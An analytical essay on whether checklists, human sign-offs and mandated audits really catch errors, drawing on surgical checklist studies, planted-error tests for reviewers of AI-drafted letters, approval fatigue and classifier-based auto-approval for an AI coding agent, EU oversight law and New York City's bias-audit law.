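Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted such high compliance. If he was right, the study measured the effect of telling hospitals to use a checklist rather than the effect of using one.

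Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result. They also suggest that earlier studies may have overstated the checklist's effect, because staff tend to perform better when they know they are being studied. Most of the other studies with large effects had combined the checklist with team training or a wider safety programme. In a later BMJ debate titled *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the evidence was insufficient, while Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande argued that the checklist saves lives.

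Self-reports can overstate how well teams use a checklist. Hospitals in Alberta reported using the surgical checklist in nearly all operations soon after its introduction, but Healthy Debate (2015) describes an audit in which observers found that teams had completed it properly in only 41%. Surgeons in the Calgary area had a strong motive to use it, because they had operated on the wrong part of the body four times a year for three years running.

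Patients whose teams completed the checklist may have been at lower risk to begin with than patients whose teams did not, so comparing the two groups doesn't settle the dispute. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made this comparison after the checklist became mandatory. Compared with the period before, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a fully completed list and 57% higher for those with none. But a team is most likely to skip the list when the patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time, and Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference. The same problem would affect a hospital that found fewer errors in AI-drafted notes with a completed checklist, because those notes might just be short and simple.

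Blaming poor use can also become a way to excuse any bad result. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths did not fall (0.9% before and 1.0% after). Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but none of the other six kinds of surgery studied showed a significant change.

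The most likely explanation is that the checklist helps when people are trained and supported in using it, though how much is uncertain, and that ordering people to use it achieves little on its own. An organisation that plans to email its staff a checklist for AI outputs and collect the completed forms should expect results closer to Ontario's than to Norway's.

### Written down, carried out and shown to work

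For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room in Copenhagen, where a nurse ticks off a 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. To measure the gap between the record and the work, they compared the ticks with what people said aloud on the video.

| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items said aloud on video |
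|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| Overall | 89% | 47% |

The team skipped the final check in nine of the 45 operations, but the records show one in 93% of them, or about 42. At least six records therefore describe a check that did not happen.

The video may understate how much the staff checked, because silently looking at a monitor was not counted, although the checklist is meant to be a conversation. It may also overstate how much they usually check, because everyone in the room had agreed to be filmed, and people may be more careful when they know they are on camera.

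A check can therefore be recorded, carried out or effective, and each of these needs its own evidence. Suppose a checklist for AI-drafted discharge letters has the item "Does every dose match the chart?" A tick is evidence that someone recorded the check. A log showing that the reviewer had the chart open beside the letter is evidence that she carried it out, though not conclusive, since she could have been looking for something else. To show that the check works, the hospital has to know how many wrong doses it catches. Ontario published the first kind of evidence, and the Copenhagen video is the second. Neither would reveal that a reviewer compares the doses carefully but misreads the units.

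### How checks become empty

**Too many items** leave too little time for each one. In Copenhagen, the check before the first cut had eight items and typically lasted 42 seconds, which would allow about five seconds per item. The team covered fewer than half of them. A long list also mixes vital items with trivial ones, and a hurried reviewer may skip the vital ones.

A reviewer can also learn to tick an item without looking if it rarely finds an error. If one letter in 1,000 has the wrong patient's name and she reads 20 a day, she will see a wrong name about once every ten weeks. She could answer "yes" for every letter and almost never be wrong. The check still matters, because a letter filed under the wrong patient could do serious harm, but it is better done by software, which can compare the two names on every letter without a lapse in attention.

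Managers make box-ticking worse when they reward completed checklists rather than the problems that reviewers catch. Under Ontario's reporting rule, a hospital that ticked every box and found nothing would have looked better than one that caught a wrong-site operation but left two forms incomplete. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described the wider pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine its system for controlling that work. The organisation then puts its effort into making the system easy to audit, and a clean audit reassures everyone whether or not the work is any good. Power's argument is about incentives and doesn't prove that any particular audit is empty, but it explains why completion rates are so attractive: they are easy to collect, and everyone involved wants them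 to be high. A legal duty to keep records can add to the pressure for a high rate.

A check also needs somebody with the authority to stop the work. The radiotherapy physicists who overlooked a gap in a target outline had been reluctant to question what they saw as the doctor's decision. In technology companies, the obstacle is often a launch date. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for assessing whether an AI system treats groups of people fairly. Fairness work in the practitioners' companies often depended on individuals acting on their own initiative. A formal checklist could support these people when they raised a problem, but only if the organisation's culture did too. The checklist was meant to start discussions rather than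 certify that a system was fair. The study didn't test whether using it made any system fairer.

A list may also narrow reviewers' attention to what is on it, though Porter's reviewers who used scenarios showed no sign of this. A narrow focus does the most harm if people treat a completed list as proof that the whole output is sound.

Finally, a signature can shift blame to the reviewer, which gives a manager less reason to ask whether the reviewer had time to read the output. When several people sign, each can assume that another has checked the work. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to show that its hazards had been found and controlled. Those involved had assumed that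 an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe, and treated the document as paperwork. According to the review, the company acting as independent adviser signed off the manufacturer's work without reading its reports, so the extra signature made the aircraft look safer without adding a check.

### Approving an AI agent's requests by habit

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as writing text, have produced a new kind of repetitive review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made an automatic mode the default for most subscribers, so that a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous) makes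 most of these decisions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%. As Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Someone has to know which commands were dangerous to tell whether users were checking them or approving them out of habit.

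Anthropic compared how often human testers and a classifier stopped dangerous commands, according to Hyrax, a software vendor whose blog relays the results. The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with people approving by habit. But the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the problem. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or they may not have recognised the commands as dangerous. More frequent breaks would help only in the first case.

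The comparison with the classifier needs some caution because Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer without interruption. The classifier's catch rate also means little without its false-alarm rate, and it missed 116 dangerous commands. Still, it would have to be much worse than reported for an unaided person clicking "approve" to be the better safeguard.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual requests. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a detection rate. The inference is still plausible, because a plan arrives once and is worth reading, whereas the 50th request to run a command looks like the 49 before it. An organisation that wants reviewers to make real decisions should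 ask for fewer of them, at the points where a rejection would change the outcome.

### Signs of box-ticking

An organisation can look for box-ticking in data that most review software already stores. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to measure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Full completion but few findings | Problems found per 1,000 answers, for each item | The AI system makes few errors |
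| Reviews too short to read the output | Time from opening to approval, compared with the word count | The reviewer read it elsewhere first |
| Identical answers across cases | Share of outputs with exactly the same set of answers | The cases really are alike |
| No output ever rejected | Rejections and corrections by each reviewer | Reviewers fix problems without recording them |
| Missed planted errors | Detection rate on the items that cover those errors | The errors were unusually hard to see |

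The Copenhagen records showed the third sign. In 31 of the 45 operations, the nurse ticked all eight items for the check before the first cut and the same 12 of the 15 items for the check before the anaesthetic. That pattern would have justified a closer look even without a camera.

Planting errors is the best way to tell whether reviewers report few errors because they aren't checking carefully or because there are few to find. Suppose a hospital has reviewers check 500 AI-drafted letters in a month with a ten-item list. They answer all 5,000 items, a completion rate of 100%, and report three letters with a wrong dose. The manager concludes that fewer than 1% of letters are faulty.

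But the hospital had planted a wrong dose in 25 other letters, with safeguards to stop any of them reaching a patient. The reviewers caught five, or 20%. In the other 20, they answered "yes" to "Does every dose match the chart?" even though one dose was wrong. If they miss real errors equally often, the three they found suggest that the 475 ordinary letters contained about 15, and that about 12 went out uncorrected. That would make the error rate about 3%, five times what the manager thought.

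The review times suggest the same thing. The median review took 40 seconds, but reading a 500-word letter at 250 words a minute takes about two minutes, even without opening the chart.

With only 25 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 7% to 41%. Even 41% is poor, so the hospital can act without a larger test, but it needs to find out why the reviewers missed the doses. If they had the chart open and still missed them, the cause may be the layout or their training, and it would be unfair to call it box-ticking.

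These measures lose their value if they become targets. Reviewers who know that managers count short reviews can leave a letter open without reading it, and a quota of rejections would lead them to reject acceptable letters. Using the figures to decide which part of the procedure to examine is safer than using them to rank reviewers.

### Remedies

**Removing items** is the easiest remedy, and cutting the radiotherapy checklist from 90 items to 18 did no apparent harm. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital where use of the surgical checklist rose from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. Staff had adapted the list to their needs, clarified what each item meant and standardised how to run it. Before that, the hospital had expected the surgeon to lead the check but had never specified the surgeon's role. These figures measure adherence, so they show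 that people will use a list that suits their work, but they don't show whether it helps them catch more errors.

How often a checklist item turns up errors can help an organisation decide whether to keep it, but only if reviewers were really checking. If they find nothing under an item in 500 outputs, the error may never occur, or they may never look for it. The organisation can find out which by planting the error in a few outputs. If reviewers catch the planted errors and real ones are very rare, the organisation can drop the item if the error would do little harm, or have software check for it if the harm would be serious.

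Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert, as long as the organisation changes them regularly. If every planted error is a wrong dose, reviewers will learn to look at doses and may neglect allergies. A hospital could plant dose errors one month, allergy errors the next and missing follow-up appointments after that, with an occasional error that no checklist item covers. There is strong evidence that planted errors reveal poor checking, but no experiment on reviewing AI outputs has shown whether rotating them improves checking over months of routine work.

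Another remedy is to require quoted evidence instead of a tick. For the dose item, the reviewer would enter the drug and dose from the chart, such as "bisoprolol 2.5 mg". She has to find the dose somewhere to do this, and a second person can verify it in seconds. The quotation must come from the source, because if she can copy it from the AI's draft, or the software fills it in for her, the entry doesn't show that she checked the chart.

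The evidence for requiring quotations is indirect. Fox's AI checkers found more omissions when they had to give a verdict on each fact from the transcript, but people may respond differently. The requirement should cover every answer, "yes" as well as "no", so that rejecting takes no more typing than approving. At 15 seconds per quotation, one item adds 50 minutes to a review of 200 letters and five items add more than four hours, so only critical items justify it.

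A free-form question at the end of a checklist lets reviewers report what the list leaves out. A specific question, such as "What is most likely to go wrong if the patient relies on this letter alone?", is harder to answer without reading the letter than "Is there anything else?", which reviewers can answer with "no". The success of overall scores in translation research is indirect evidence that reviewers notice things a fixed scheme misses. The free-form question can also become a formality, and a sign of this is that most reviewers give the same short answer. The organisation can also count how many answers led to a correction or a new checklist item.

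None of these remedies replaces watching the work now and then. After the 41% result, Alberta's health authority repeated its audits every month. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes a lighter version at a hospital in Graz, where independent observers made snapshot visits to operating theatres, rated how well teams carried out each phase and reported what could improve. For AI review, an observer could sit beside a reviewer for ten letters. Reviewers will be more careful while someone watches, so the procedure will look better than it usually is, but the observer can notice problems that the data don't show, such as a chart that takes four minutes to load.

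### The case for a formal record

Defenders of paperwork can reply that even a purely formal record helps accountability. It shows who approved an output and when, so an investigator knows where to start. A person who has to sign may also take a little more care. In Deloitte's case, a log would at least have identified whom to ask about the citations. The Nimrod inquiry could establish who had failed to do what partly because the people involved had left written records.

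This is a good argument for recording facts that someone can later verify, such as which source a reviewer opened, what she found there and how long she spent, but a weaker one for ticks. A false tick can make an investigator think a check took place, and it can reassure people who would otherwise have arranged a real one. If a hospital knows that reviewers have 40 seconds per letter, an honest record would be "approved without checking the doses". That would still identify who approved the letter, and the next doctor would know to look at the chart.

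## When a law or an outside auditor requires the review

Rules on reviewing AI outputs vary widely in what they require. A rule may require only that a person takes part in the decision, in which case a hospital that records "approved without checking the doses" may still be complying. A rule may also require a documented procedure, such as a yearly audit, or proof that the procedure finds errors. European law mostly requires a person to take part, under certain conditions, and New York City requires a yearly audit of some hiring software. Neither sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

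### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" during use. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output.

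Awareness of automation bias is easy to document but may have little to do with finding errors. A supplier could put a warning in the manual, and a hospital could keep a list of the staff who attended training on the bias. In Accenture's experiment, the readers who found more errors did not report being more aware of what to look for. Similarly, a reviewer may understand automation bias well and still miss a wrong dose.

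Regulators and courts could interpret "effectively" to require more. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when a person understands a system's limits well enough, and predicts that testing for compliance will be complex. Planting errors for reviewers to find would be one way to test compliance, but Article 14 does not require it.

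Responsibility is also divided between the supplier and the organisation that uses the system. The supplier builds in some safeguards and identifies others for the organisation to implement. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, the supplier provides the button for rejecting a draft letter, while the hospital decides whether the doctor has 40 seconds or four minutes to read it. If she misses an error, the supplier and the hospital can each blame the other.

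Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The second check adds less if both people make the same mistakes, which is likely when they look at the same suggested match. The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a wrong match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

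No one can yet study how these duties work in practice. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European rule that has applied since 2018, deals more closely with what the human reviewer does. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly serious, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. A bank can avoid the rule by having an employee make the decision, which creates an incentive to add a person who doesn't actually review anything.

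Guidelines from the European data-protection authorities therefore require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A loan officer who sees only a credit score and an "approve" button would fail this test, even if she reads the score carefully. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

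In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a research fellow at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when they plan oversight under the AI Act. The GDPR test would rule out the emptiest reviews, but it checks the reviewer's authority and access to data rather than her results. A reviewer with full authority and all the data can still miss most of the errors.

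### What New York's bias audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023, so researchers have been able to study its results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

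The audit evaluates a whole system on a set of data, not individual decisions. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main calculation with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get the women's impact ratio of 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a procedure may be discriminatory.

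Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing the figure, and the city's guidance does not require employers to act on the result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. Other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates.

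The ratio can be misleading when applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose that in the example above, another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. If they were all women, the tool selected 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a tool met the four-fifths rule.

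The law specifies which ratios an audit must report but leaves much of the procedure open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors largely decide for themselves how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore publish the same kind of table after doing quite different work.

### Few employers posted audits

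In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, with 11 employers having published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

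It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. A missing audit could have several explanations:

- the employer did not use such a tool, or had never heard of the law;
- it had decided that the law did not cover its tool;
- it was still waiting for an auditor;
- it had an audit but chose not to publish it;
- it had published the audit where the students could not find it.

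The researchers call this null compliance, because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. From the replies, the researchers also learned of two audits that their search had missed.

Employers have so much discretion because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview needs no audit. The GDPR has a similar exception for decisions that involve a person, but its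 guidelines at least require that involvement to be meaningful.

The audits that employers publish may also be the most favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

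Employers have a financial reason to keep a bad result private. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which is less than a discrimination lawsuit could cost, and a published audit might help the person who sues. The risk of a lawsuit may have grown since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to state explicitly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. The amendment makes a poor ratio matter more but also gives employers another reason not to publish one.

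### Two checks of the same 32 companies

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. DCWP had identified one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems.

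The city did have a written procedure for such reviews, DCWP's formal "Enforcement Workbook", but DCWP did not use it or consult the city's technology office about possible violations. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) interprets the result as a sign that the city's criteria had gaps and its review did not cover all of the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Their firm helps employers with such audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

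The comparison is uncertain evidence for structured review, though it is the only one here in which two public bodies checked the same published documents. If all 17 problems were real and included the one DCWP had found, DCWP found at most 6% of the real problems. But nobody has established that they were real. DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully, though it said it might look at some. The Comptroller's auditors were also different people with more reason to find fault, and they may have applied a stricter standard. A stricter standard alone can change the count greatly, as it did with Fox's AI checkers.

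The 32 companies also do not represent New York's employers. The city took them from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that listed companies with published audits. An employer that had published no audit could not be in the sample, so neither check could detect the most obvious violation, which is failing to publish a required audit.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and the complaint system worked badly. The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 information line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. To complain, an applicant would also need to know that a tool had scored her and that the law covered it, and the missing notice was meant to tell her that.

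DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not research why it received so few complaints or set up a process for finding violations without them. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that most employers comply, because applicants who don't know that a tool scored them are unlikely to complain about it.

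Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division at DCWP, whose new commissioner previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, but the ratios in them would still measure only what they do now.

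### Newer laws and outside audits of AI developers

Illinois and Connecticut regulate AI in employment without requiring a bias audit like New York's. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees when they use it in employment decisions. Employers can choose their own checks, but they are liable for a discriminatory outcome even if they carried out all of them. From October 2027, Connecticut will also require notices, and evidence of anti-bias testing can count when someone brings a discrimination claim.

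Other measures, including SB 315 in Illinois and AB 1405 in California, concern audits of the companies that develop AI systems. AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

New York's experience suggests asking of any such measure whether the developer decides for itself if an audit is due, what the auditor can examine, whether a bad result has consequences, and who checks the auditor's work. A register alone doesn't settle any of these questions. The public can use it to identify the auditors, which is useful when an audit turns out to be wrong, but a registered auditor may still have seen only the documents the developer chose to provide.

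### Do mandates protect people or reassure them?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as recognise when an algorithm is wrong and override it. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

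Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting it, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public and its representatives would then review the proposal. This moves the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

The first step of Green's argument is too strong if it means that review never works, since the physicists who checked the RPA's plans found most of the planted errors. But those physicists worked in a relevant profession and had a source to compare the plans with and, in one round, a checklist built from known failures. A law that requires "human oversight" guarantees none of these conditions, so Green is right that a legislator cannot assume such oversight will work.

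Local Law 144 requires an audit rather than a human overseer, but the second step of the argument also applies to it. Gerchick and colleagues cite news reports from 2023 that wrongly described the law as making companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". A manager or job applicant who believed those reports would have trusted the audited tools more than the audits justified.

However, there is little evidence that the law increased employers' use of flawed tools, and some evidence that it reduced it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because the law does not require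 employers to measure bias in the human decisions that replaced the software.

Supporters of mandates can argue that without one, nobody outside the company learns anything. Their case depends on three benefits, each of which New York only partly achieved.

Audits are **comparable** when everyone must report the same figures. Because the law prescribes the impact ratio, Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset, which would have been impossible if each employer had chosen its own measure. Compiling the dataset took six researchers hundreds of hours, since the city keeps no central collection and the results were in formats ranging from web pages to slide presentations. Employers may also use data pooled from several companies with the same software, so a ratio doesn't necessarily describe the employer that publishes it.

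A public record also lets outsiders contest the result, and the New York evidence is strongest on this point. The Comptroller's auditors could find 17 potential problems only because the audits were public, and the city knew which companies to examine because researchers had already tracked down their audits. But the record can easily be lost. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors overwrote the previous audit by posting each new one at the same web address. They had to drop one audit from their study because it disappeared before they had saved it properly.

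The third benefit is that someone is accountable for the result. Local Law 144 makes the employer accountable, although the vendor usually built the software and holds the data an auditor needs. The employer can avoid the law by deciding that it doesn't cover the tool. So far, DCWP has had to account for its work most fully, because the Comptroller had the power to examine its files and publish what was in them.

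New York City could cheaply fix the weakness that did most to undermine all three benefits. It could require employers that use hiring software but consider themselves exempt to file a signed statement naming the tool and explaining how much weight recruiters give its score. Inspectors could then compare a sample of those statements with actual hiring decisions. This would let the city distinguish an employer without a tool from one with a tool and no audit, though nobody appears to have tried it under Local Law 144.

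The equivalent rule for human reviewers would require an organisation to report how many planted errors its reviewers caught, and how many correct outputs they wrongly flagged, under their normal workload. An outside auditor could supply the planted errors so that the organisation can't choose easy ones. The hospital whose doctors have 40 seconds per letter would then have to report that they catch 20% of planted errors, or give them more time.
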